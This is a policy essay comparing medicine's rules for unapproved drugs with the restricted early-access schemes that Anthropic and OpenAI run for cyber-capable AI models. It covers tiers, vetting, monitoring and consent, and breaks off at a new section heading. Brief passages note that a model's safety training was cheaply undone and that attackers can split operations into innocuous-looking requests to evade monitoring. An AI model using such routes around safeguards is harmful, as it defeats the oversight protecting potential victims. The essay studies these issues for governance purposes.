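# Consent-based early access to risky AI capabilities: what medicine's rules for unapproved drugs and infection trials can and cannot teach

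## What is consent-based early access to a risky AI capability?

Consent-based early access means releasing a dangerous AI capability to a limited group of people or organisations who have agreed to its risks and conditions, either before a public release or instead of one. The idea comes from medicine, where seriously ill patients sometimes take drugs that no regulator has approved, and healthy volunteers sometimes let researchers infect them. In 2026 AI developers began running schemes that look similar, mostly for models with strong computer security skills. It is an open question whether these schemes are similar enough to the medical cases for medicine's rules to be useful.

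In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had to decide who could use a new model that could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic could keep the model to itself, leaving the flaws for somebody else's model to find. It could sell the model to everyone, but that would equip attackers as well as the people who write patches. Instead, it offered the model only to companies and organisations that build or maintain critical software.

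### Kinds of release

Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its skill with software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful ends. A bank can use it to find flaws to patch, and a thief can use it to find a way in. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that AI is dual-use at a further level, because people can modify a system built only for good purposes to serve bad ones. A developer therefore has to consider both how people will use a model and what they could turn it into.

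*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to an AI model, from no access outside the company to free download of every component. For early access, the most important questions are who gets the model and how much of that access the developer can later withdraw.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
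| Withholding | The developer's own staff | Everything |
| Restricted access programme | Approved users, under stated conditions | Any user's access, while the model stays on servers the developer controls |
| Staged release | Successively wider groups, or users with successively fewer limits | Depends on whether a stage includes the model's files |
| General release | Anyone who signs up or pays | Any user's access, though the developer knows much less about each user |
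| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing |

Weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. But people who can get a model's weights may not be able to afford to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of the processors needed to run one large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, at $200,000 or more.

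### From GPT-2 to vetted users

The practice of releasing a language model gradually dates to February 2019. OpenAI had built GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, and feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published only a much smaller version. A May update to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this method "staged release" and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time, with pauses in which people could study each one and discuss its effects. OpenAI gave the public successively larger versions until November, when it released the full model with 1.5 billion parameters (the learned values that the weights file contains). The term now more often refers to releasing a single model in stages, to different groups of people or under different sets of limits.

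OpenAI also shared the larger versions early with selected partners, who studied them. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the medium one. OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. It is hard to say how much these findings affected the decision, since OpenAI also wrote that it had kept to its original plan in order to give others a complete test case. OpenAI could not recall the weights of any version after releasing them.

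When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it instead kept the weights private and let approved customers send text to the model and get text back through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few customers could have run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse. Staff reviewed each application before it went live, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who its end users were. OpenAI said it would cut off uses such as harassment and spam, and it planned to broaden access over time.

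Shevlane named this arrangement "structured access" and argued for it. A model is information, which people can copy, and also a tool, which they can use without owning. A developer who controls only how much information to release has no good option, because information that is enough for the useful applications is also enough for the harmful ones. Microsoft researchers had this problem with their chatbot DialoGPT. Worried by its offensive replies, they published the model without the code that produces text, so users could not run it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Information can also leak. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI tried to begin with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A developer who keeps the model and lets people use it as a tool can log what they do, change the rules and end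 their access.

Shevlane also distinguished limits built into the model from limits built into the procedure for reaching it, such as vetting. In 2026, developers moved towards vetting. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for people who defend computer systems. By April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported, the company was concentrating less on restricting what its models could do and more on checking who was using them. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general release with safeguards against hacking. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got a version with the same level of capability but some safeguards lifted, so a user's identity determined which version they could use.

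This gives developers considerable influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a new power centre in which AI companies help decide which defenders may use the best tools. Shevlane had anticipated this complaint and replied that open release does not share out power either, because users can do as they like but have no say over what others do. That is a fair reply to advocates of open weights, but it does not justify leaving the decision with the developer, so Shevlane suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the standards.

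### Access for use and access for testing

Before release, developers invite some outsiders, such as government institutes and specialist organisations, to test a model for dangerous abilities. These evaluators must report their findings to the developer. An early user, as the term is used here, wants the model to do a job, such as scanning a bank's own software for the bank. Anything learned about the model from that use is a by-product.

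Testers' and defenders' access also differs in depth and length. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access into three levels: black-box (sending queries and reading the answers), grey-box (a limited view of the model's internal workings) and white-box (full access to those workings, with the ability to retrain the model). Most testers get black-box access and little time. Two testers, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A defender who uses a model on real systems for months will see things that a tester cannot see in days, but only things that come up in the work. The defender also has no duty to look for the worst the model can do.

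Testing carries some of the same risk as use. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could take a version of the model that never refuses and use it for a cyberattack. The roles of tester and user can also overlap. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that auditors work during a staged release, but noted that people might think auditors would lose their early access if they published unflattering results. It proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose the early recipients instead of the developer. An early user who depends on the model for daily work has, if anything, more to lose by complaining than an auditor does.

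### The medical comparison and its four parts

Expanded access is the US procedure that lets doctors treat seriously ill patients with an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial. It is for patients who have no satisfactory treatments left and cannot wait for approval.

A challenge trial is a study in which researchers deliberately infect consenting volunteers to test a vaccine or learn about a disease. The volunteers are usually healthy adults, and doctors watch them closely throughout.

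These practices differ in whom they are meant to benefit. Expanded access is meant to help the patient who takes the drug, while volunteers in a challenge trial take on risk to benefit society. Early access to a cyber-capable model falls somewhere between. The bank wants to fix its own systems, but its patches may also protect its customers, and the developer may learn from its experience whether a wider release would be safe.

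Nobody has established a scheme for releasing AI under medical rules, and there are reasons to doubt that those rules would carry over. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, observes that drug testing is designed to find out whether a product harms the people who take it, not whether people would use it to harm others. According to the essay, drug development has little or no history of harming anyone but customers, while there is a strong suspicion that AI could gravely harm bystanders. On this account, AI developers can learn a great deal from medicine about detecting adverse events, but they need other methods to protect against abuse.

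The comparison is still worth testing piece by piece. Both medical practices combine, to different degrees, informed agreement by the person who goes first, selection of who may do so, monitoring with the power to stop, and data used to help decide whether to widen access. AI programmes already have some of these elements.

Selection is the most developed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026, and security professionals apply for the one that suits their work. This is an improvement on two years earlier, when Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, called developers' access decisions ad hoc and opaque. They noted that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

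Monitoring is also present, and is easier in AI than in much of medicine because every request passes through servers where the developer can log it. According to an earlier version of the programme's page, applicants had to let Anthropic retain their data. OpenAI relaxes its automatic refusals for vetted defenders but still blocks activity such as credential theft and the exploitation of other people's systems. But the power to stop has limits. Solaiman warns that a developer cannot fully see whether users share their screens or logins, and closing an account cannot undo what its holder has already learned about a software flaw.

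Early access to AI already returns some data. Two years after GPT-3's launch, OpenAI reported that misuse had often taken different forms from those it had feared most, and that deployment had taught it far more about safety than research alone could have. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* presents the restricted preview of Mythos as the way the company learns to release the capability broadly. The link between such data and decisions about access is much less developed. In its April announcement, Anthropic made wider release depend on better safeguards but named no test that those safeguards had to pass, and a public version followed in less than three months. Kembery and Reed had proposed that developers commit beforehand to the conditions under which they would extend access to a group or withdraw it. Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can, for the most part, decide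 for itself whether its evidence is good enough to put its product on the market.

Informed agreement is the least developed part of today's programmes. Early users agree to identity checks, data retention, stronger account security and rules about which systems they may probe. These are promises about the user's own conduct, and they protect the developer and the public from the user. A patient's consent instead rests on what the sponsor (the body that supplies the drug and is responsible for its use) has disclosed about dangers to the patient. An AI developer could make a comparable disclosure to an early user, for instance that the model might damage the systems it is meant to examine. But this would cover only the risks to the user, and the owner of another system that the model breaks into would not have agreed to anything.

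## How do today's restricted AI access programmes work?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run restricted access programmes for people who defend computer systems. The models they sell to the general public have safeguards that get in the way of security work. Training teaches the models to refuse some requests, such as for help stealing passwords. Classifiers, which are separate automated filters, look for signs of an attack and can block the exchange. When a developer approves someone for a restricted programme, it usually relaxes some of these safeguards on their account.

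Safety filters hinder cyber defenders because their requests are hard to distinguish from attackers' requests. Anthropic errs on the side of blocking. Its public models have filters that stop most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anyone can still ask these models to review code or patch a known flaw, but asking them to analyse malware or prove that a flaw is exploitable may trigger the filters.

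In June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public and restricted access to its counterpart, Claude Mythos 5 (Poireault, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, 2026). The November versions follow the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they share one underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos users today therefore have much the same model as the public, with fewer filters, whereas the April users of Mythos Preview had a model that nobody else could use.

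### Project Glasswing, a closed list

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. There was no general application process, though open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme. Anthropic expected members to scan their own and open-source code for flaws, examine finished programs without their source code, and run simulated attacks on their own systems.

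Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover members' use of the model. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Members were to share information with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly on the lessons within 90 days. The agreements contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic loosened in May, according to *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* in Becker's Hospital Review.

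In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, based in more than 15 countries. Many of the organisations work in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

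Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the project's members. A successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. So Anthropic selected members largely for the harm to others that they could prevent. This is a sensible way to use a scarce and dangerous tool, but it favours large organisations, and a small company with weak defences would rarely qualify, however much it needed help.

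Anthropic later tried to reach some of these defenders by other means. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a fund that offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. In October Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, which sends models and engineers to defenders of infrastructure such as power grids and offers free scans to open-source projects. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had by then helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws, but Anthropic conceded that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

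The June expansion also shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a developer's reasons for widening access. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later it announced Fable 5. Outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had been nearly finished or Anthropic had decided to accept weaker ones for the time being, because it had not said what test the safeguards had to pass.

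### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which based access on users' identity, on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. The launch coincided with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI described as its most capable yet at cybersecurity. Security researchers and teams who needed more permissive models could ask to join a separate, invitation-only level. Everyone with trusted access still had to follow OpenAI's ordinary usage policies, which prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission. OpenAI also used automated monitoring to detect suspicious activity.

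In April OpenAI added further tiers, giving more powerful capabilities to users who passed stricter checks. The top tier offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model with fewer restrictions on tasks such as vulnerability research. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to the programme as a whole, but would at first give the new model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters, "No one should be in ..." in cybersecurity.

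The first participants nonetheless looked much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 large banks, security firms and technology companies that had signed up. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Glasswing. OpenAI separately gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to test the model's abilities and safeguards.

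By late November OpenAI was also taking applications for Daybreak, which offers its most capable models to vetted businesses and security practitioners for dual-use security work. Applicants identify themselves, describe their professional use, and agree to answer further questions before and after they get access. One of the first questions is whether they are a government body or work on behalf of one. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the company does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse and uses them alongside its other safeguards.

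With a closed list of a few dozen members, a developer can learn about each one and direct a scarce tool to the software that most people depend on. But every other defender goes without the tool, and the developer has to guess in advance who matters. Identity checks can open access to far more people, including the researcher who happens to notice a flaw in an obscure program. They discourage misuse by making users easier to trace, but they reveal little about what a user will do. An employee with genuine credentials can still use the tool against their employer, and a thief can take over an approved account.

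Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's design. In June, while Anthropic was still adding organisations to a closed list, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, which is more than any company could choose by hand.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April for customers whose legitimate requests were blocked by the filters on its ordinary models. They could fill in a form asking Anthropic to adjust the filters. In September Anthropic was still sending approved customers a standard notice, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which said the filters would no longer block activities such as basic penetration testing (authorised simulated attacks). The change covered only the uses the customer had described, and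 Anthropic would continue to block work on ransomware, mass data theft and the systems attackers use to control hacked machines.

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced this single level with three and added the Mythos models to all of them. Glasswing's members moved to the highest level without a new review for current models and kept their existing terms for the models they already used.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
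|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, with delays from high demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

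An organisation submits one application, giving its legal name, address and registration number and describing what its security team does. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Defense Access, organisations also attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and that they replace their API keys (the credentials their software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer allows long-lived keys.

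Red Team Access is named after red teams, groups that attack their own organisation's systems, or a client's, to find weaknesses. Its applicants must attest to measures such as background checks and company-controlled devices, and must supply evidence of their work. A security firm can offer, for example, a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Such credits may be losing value as evidence, since AI models now help less skilled people find flaws. In-house and government red teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

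Anthropic and the US government jointly review every Specialized Access application in depth. Anthropic lists several reasons for refusing an organisation at any level, including that its main business is outside defence or that Anthropic cannot confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers whether the applicant might pass the capability to others or be forced to give them access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier receives access at that tier while the review continues, and anyone refused can apply again after seven days.

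Approval covers only work on the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure, and bug bounty work, in which companies pay independent researchers for the flaws they report. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and check the results, and the client never sends the model a request or sees its raw output. Anthropic has also begun to accept some defensive products that customers use directly, as long as those customers cannot direct the model. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. These rules are a form of containment, because they stop an approved firm from becoming an unofficial distributor of the model.

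Some uses are off limits at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), election interference and physical damage. The programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so an approved power company gets no extra help with biology. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for that. Mythos 5 was built for both cybersecurity and biology, and AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* lists drug design and biodefence screening among the model's uses. OpenAI also has a restricted biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

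### Watching users and ending access

The Cyber Verification Program still requires data retention, which Anthropic uses to look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and by default Anthropic also requires that people be able to review the flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, does not yet support human review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join the program through it.

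Some organisations have contracts under which Anthropic keeps none of their prompts or answers. The original application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded these organisations. They can now join for internal work if they hold an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to keep sensitive data from a supplier, but the exemption weakens monitoring. An attacker can divide an operation into many requests that each look harmless, and the pattern is hard to see without stored records.

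Anthropic is working on a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which became available for public testing on 24 November but was not yet generally available in early December. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes it as a way to detect misuse spread over many requests while keeping conversations in the customer's own cloud storage.

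When Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion". Serving outside customers without approval is also grounds for removal. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the number of users for its tier, all its workspaces automatically lose their special access until the number falls. Anthropic reported that in 2026 the US government used export controls to order a halt to all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

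### Access in December 2026

Anthropic has widened access to its Mythos models much faster than access to their most dangerous uses. In early December it was offering Mythos 5.2 at every level of the Cyber Verification Program, whereas eight months earlier it had limited the model's predecessor, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations. Mythos 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport could apply and hope for an answer in two days, but could get only Defense Access, which does not cover writing exploits or simulating attacks.

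At the same time, Anthropic has become more cautious about releasing models to the public. In late November, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as writing that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which Amodei said had fallen short of the standard that more capable models require.

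The pause applies to new models, so the public can still use Fable 5.2. Amodei's statement was about general release, so Anthropic can still offer a newer model to approved users first, as it did with Mythos Preview. If it does, restricted access will again mean getting a model early as well as getting one with fewer filters.

The decision is also the clearest case so far of a developer holding back a release because its safeguards did not meet a standard. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. On that view, pausing was the responsible choice. But Anthropic set the standard, ran the tests and will decide when the filters are good enough.

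### Consent or contract?

A patient's consent depends on being told the dangers, but the documents that AI companies give their early users are not meant for that purpose. In its September approval notice, Anthropic told the customer which activities it had unblocked, which remained blocked, and that it would monitor the account and could revoke the change. The only drawback it mentioned for the user was that the filters might still interrupt legitimate work. Its current instructions for applicants contain a similar warning. Neither document describes what might happen if the model damaged the user's systems or acted beyond its instructions.

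Users accept largely the same legal terms as for ordinary software. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supplies Mythos 5 as a preview and a "Beta Service", under its usual service terms and a licence for the model. Under an archived version of Anthropic's customer terms, for example, the customer owns the model's output, and Anthropic may not train models on material from paying customers. These clauses set out the rights of buyer and seller, but they do not help the buyer decide whether a risk is worth taking.

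OpenAI used a similar contract when it gave safety researchers early access to models such as o3-mini. The *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited the researchers to safety work and barred them from sharing their access. OpenAI could read their prompts and remove features without notice. It also classed the access as a beta service, which it could change, interrupt or cancel. The terms did not describe how the model might cause harm.

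Anthropic's launch announcement for Glasswing refers readers to the model's system card, a public document about its capabilities and safety properties. A competent security team would probably read it before using the model on important systems. But the published steps for joining the Cyber Verification Program only require applicants to complete the form and accept the terms, with no mention of reading a system card. In a medical trial, by contrast, researchers explain the risks as part of obtaining participants' agreement.

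OpenAI admits that Daybreak's checks will not stop all misuse, which comes closer to disclosing the risk. But applicants are the ones who read this, while the people most at risk are the possible victims of an applicant who lies. Anthropic requires someone with authority over a system to approve each red-team test, so a person whose system is at risk does consent. However, that person is often a colleague of the testers, and the customers who rely on the system have no say.

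The case for treating early access as an ordinary purchase was stronger when access went to about 50 organisations than it is now that individuals can apply with a photo ID. Most of the first users were large organisations with lawyers and security experts, so they could weigh the risks far better than a sick patient can, and they risked money and data rather than their health. But even when the buyer is a bank, a developer that has tested a model for months knows things about its failures that the buyer does not.

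These agreements are therefore more like ordinary contracts than informed consent. The table compares each cyber programme with the four parts of the medical model.

| Programme | Informed agreement | Selection | Monitoring and power to stop | Data for decisions on wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Members signed agreements with confidentiality terms; a public system card described the model | Anthropic chose about 200 organisations, mainly for the harm that an attack on their software could do | New members had to meet security requirements; members now join the Cyber Verification Program for newer models | Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days but published no test for wider release |
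| Cyber Verification Program | Users accept the programme's terms; the instructions warn of blocked work | Anyone doing security work can apply, and checks rise over three tiers | Anthropic retains data, with exemptions, reviews flagged activity and can withdraw access | Users' reports of mistaken blocks help Anthropic refine its filters |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Users accept OpenAI's ordinary policies and terms of service | OpenAI checks identity, with stricter checks for more capable models | Automated monitors look for suspicious activity | OpenAI said it would adapt the programme to what it learned from early participants |
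| Daybreak | The application form states that the checks will not prevent all misuse | Businesses and practitioners identify themselves and describe their work | OpenAI's existing cyber safeguards continue to apply | Members agree to answer OpenAI's questions after they get access |

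## How does medicine give patients drugs that are not yet approved?

Early users of AI models sign something close to an ordinary contract, but in the United States, a patient who wants an unapproved drug, their doctor and the company supplying it must all meet legal conditions first. A company normally cannot supply a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, approves it. The FDA bases its decision on trials in three phases. Phase 1 tests a drug on about 20 to 80 people, mainly to learn whether it is safe enough to keep testing. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 up to several thousand.

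Drug trials take years, and some patients will die before they end. These patients can legally get a drug before approval through expanded access, which the FDA supervises, or under the Right to Try Act of 2018, which lets a patient, a doctor and a company go ahead without the FDA's permission.

### Who qualifies for expanded access

The FDA must determine three things before a patient can receive an unapproved drug through expanded access, according to the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal rules. First, the patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no comparable or satisfactory alternative. Second, the possible benefit justifies the risks, and the risks are not unreasonable for someone with that disease. Third, supplying the drug will not interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval.

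Under these rules, a disease is serious if it substantially affects daily life, and a short illness that clears up by itself usually does not count. A disease is immediately life-threatening if it is reasonably likely to kill the patient within months, or likely to cause premature death without early treatment. The application must list the treatments doctors would ordinarily try first, or explain why the unapproved drug is a better choice.

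The condition about trials protects future patients. Someone who can get a drug for certain has less reason to enter a trial that might assign them a placebo, and if enough people stayed out, nobody would find out whether the drug worked.

Giving a patient an unapproved drug requires five parties. The patient must give informed consent. A licensed physician directs the treatment and takes on some of a researcher's duties, such as reporting side effects. The company must be willing to supply the drug, though no law requires it to. The FDA must authorise the treatment, and an institutional review board (an ethics committee) must review it.

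### Three sizes of programme

The regulations require more evidence about a drug as the number of patients grows.

| Programme | Whom it serves | Evidence required | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | Someone who cannot get the drug through a trial or another programme | The physician judges that the drug's probable risk is no greater than the disease's | Usually one course of treatment, with a written summary of the results |
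| Intermediate group | Patients who cannot join a trial, or who need a drug that nobody is developing, for example because the disease is too rare | Enough safety data to justify a trial of about the same size, and early signs that the drug works or plausibly could | The FDA reviews each year whether the programme should continue |
| Treatment protocol | A large population, while trials continue or after they end | For serious disease, ordinarily phase 3 data or compelling phase 2 data; for immediately life-threatening disease, a reasonable basis for thinking the drug may work without unreasonable risk | The company must be actively seeking approval |

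A new application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA clears it earlier. In an emergency, an FDA official can give permission by telephone to treat one patient, and the doctor or company then has 15 working days to send the paperwork. The FDA can also halt any programme.

The FDA refuses very few requests. It allowed 17,806 of the 17,964 new applications for single patients in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, or 99%, according to its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. A third of these applications were emergency requests for biological products in fiscal 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the share is still 99% when that year is excluded. For the two larger kinds of programme, the FDA allowed 313 of 350 requests, or 89%, including those that companies filed under existing applications.

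These figures leave out patients whose requests never reached the FDA. Critics quoted in the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access INDs* say barriers keep vast numbers of patients from applying. The drug company is often the most important barrier. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA has said that companies turn down most requests, often because of limited supply or safety concerns. Supporters of Right to Try suspect that companies also fear a bad outcome outside a trial could hurt a drug's chances of approval or lead to a lawsuit.

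Patients who get a drug this way often take one that will not reach the market soon, if ever. RAPS describes an analysis of 408 drugs that patients received through expanded access in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. By September 2015, the FDA had approved 30% of them.

### AIDS and the demand for earlier access

Companies had long supplied some unapproved drugs for treatment, but only informally. The FDA first wrote a rule for the practice in May 1987, when AIDS was killing thousands of Americans a year and AZT was the only approved drug for it. For many patients, a clinical trial was the only chance of getting another drug, so the rules for entering trials in effect determined who got treatment.

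The activist group ACT UP formed in New York in March 1987. In October 1988, about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster approvals and access for people excluded from trials. The government responded with a policy called the parallel track, which it proposed in 1990 and adopted in 1992. The policy let people with AIDS who could not join a trial take a promising drug while the trial continued. More than 20,000 people had already received the antiviral drug ddI outside its trials before the FDA approved it in 1991.

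ACT UP was two months old when the 1987 rule appeared, so it deserves more credit for the later widening of access than for the rule itself. The activists' lasting contribution was to make officials consider the harm of making patients wait as well as the harm of a bad drug. They also showed that a regulator could widen access without abandoning clinical trials.

### The Abigail Alliance case

In 2003 the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, a group of terminally ill patients and their supporters, asked the FDA to let companies sell some drugs after phase 1. The FDA had already told the group that its ideas would give "almost total weight" to early availability and too little to knowing a drug's benefits and dangers. The Alliance sued, arguing that the Constitution gave dying patients with no approved options a right to such drugs.

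A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2006, but the full court overruled it the next year by eight votes to two. *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007) applied an earlier Supreme Court test that protects a right the Constitution does not mention only if it is "deeply rooted" in the nation's history and traditions.

The Alliance argued that until 1962 the government had left doctors and patients to judge whether a drug worked. The court replied that governments had regulated drug safety for much longer, beginning with a Virginia law of 1736, and had tightened the rules as science made it possible to measure the risks. It added that a lack of past regulation does not prove that a right exists, since speed limits are also recent and nobody has a constitutional right to drive as fast as they like.

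The Alliance also relied on old legal principles that let people in mortal danger protect themselves. The court went through them in turn:

- **Necessity** can excuse breaking a law to avoid a greater evil, but not where the legislature has already weighed the choice, as Congress had in its drug laws.
- **Interference with rescue** makes it wrong to block aid that someone needs to survive. But nobody can know that an experimental drug is necessary until the trials are over, and the court cited a figure that only 5% of cancer drugs entering trials win approval.
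- **Self-defence** permits reasonable force against an attacker, and the court did not accept that taking an unproven and possibly unsafe drug was comparable.

Because no fundamental right was at stake, the government needed only a rational reason for its policy, and protecting patients from drugs of unknown effect was enough. The majority stressed that phase 1 trials show only that a drug is safe enough for further testing under close supervision. It cited torcetrapib, a heart drug that Pfizer withdrew from a trial of more than 15,000 patients because patients taking it were dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo.

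Judge Rogers dissented, arguing that the case concerned a person's right to try to save her own life, which the law had long respected. She accepted that the government might have good reasons to limit that right, but thought it should have to prove them. Her objection is serious because the majority described the right narrowly, which made historical support for it much harder to find. The majority held that elected politicians should decide how to strike the balance, and did not rule on whether the FDA had struck it correctly. It also noted that the FDA had proposed new expanded access rules in December 2006, while the case was pending. The agency adopted them in 2009.

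### What the Right to Try Act removed

The U.S. Congress' *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018), which President Trump signed in May 2018, gave patients much of what the Alliance had wanted. A patient qualifies if they have a life-threatening disease, have run out of approved options and cannot join a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify the last two points, and the manufacturer may not pay the doctor for doing so. The drug must have completed phase 1 and still be in active development.

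The law removes the need for FDA authorisation and ethics board review. It also lifts the detailed federal rules on informed consent. The patient must still consent in writing, but the law does not list what the doctor has to disclose. Companies report on use once a year. When the FDA decides whether to approve the drug, it generally cannot count a bad outcome against it unless the outcome is critical to judging safety.

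Patients also give up legal protection. They cannot sue the manufacturer over a drug it supplied in line with the law, and they can sue the doctor only for serious misconduct such as gross negligence. A company can refuse a request without being liable, so the law gives patients only a right to ask for a drug.

Few companies have agreed to supply drugs under the Right to Try law. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. These are at most 21 different drugs, since one supplied in two periods would be counted twice. Companies must tell the FDA how many patients they treated, but the published summary gives only the number of drugs. Trump has said the law saved thousands of lives, but FactCheck.org asked the White House for evidence and received none (*No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, 2026). According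 to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, it is unknown whether more patients have received unapproved drugs since the law passed.

### Autonomy against oversight

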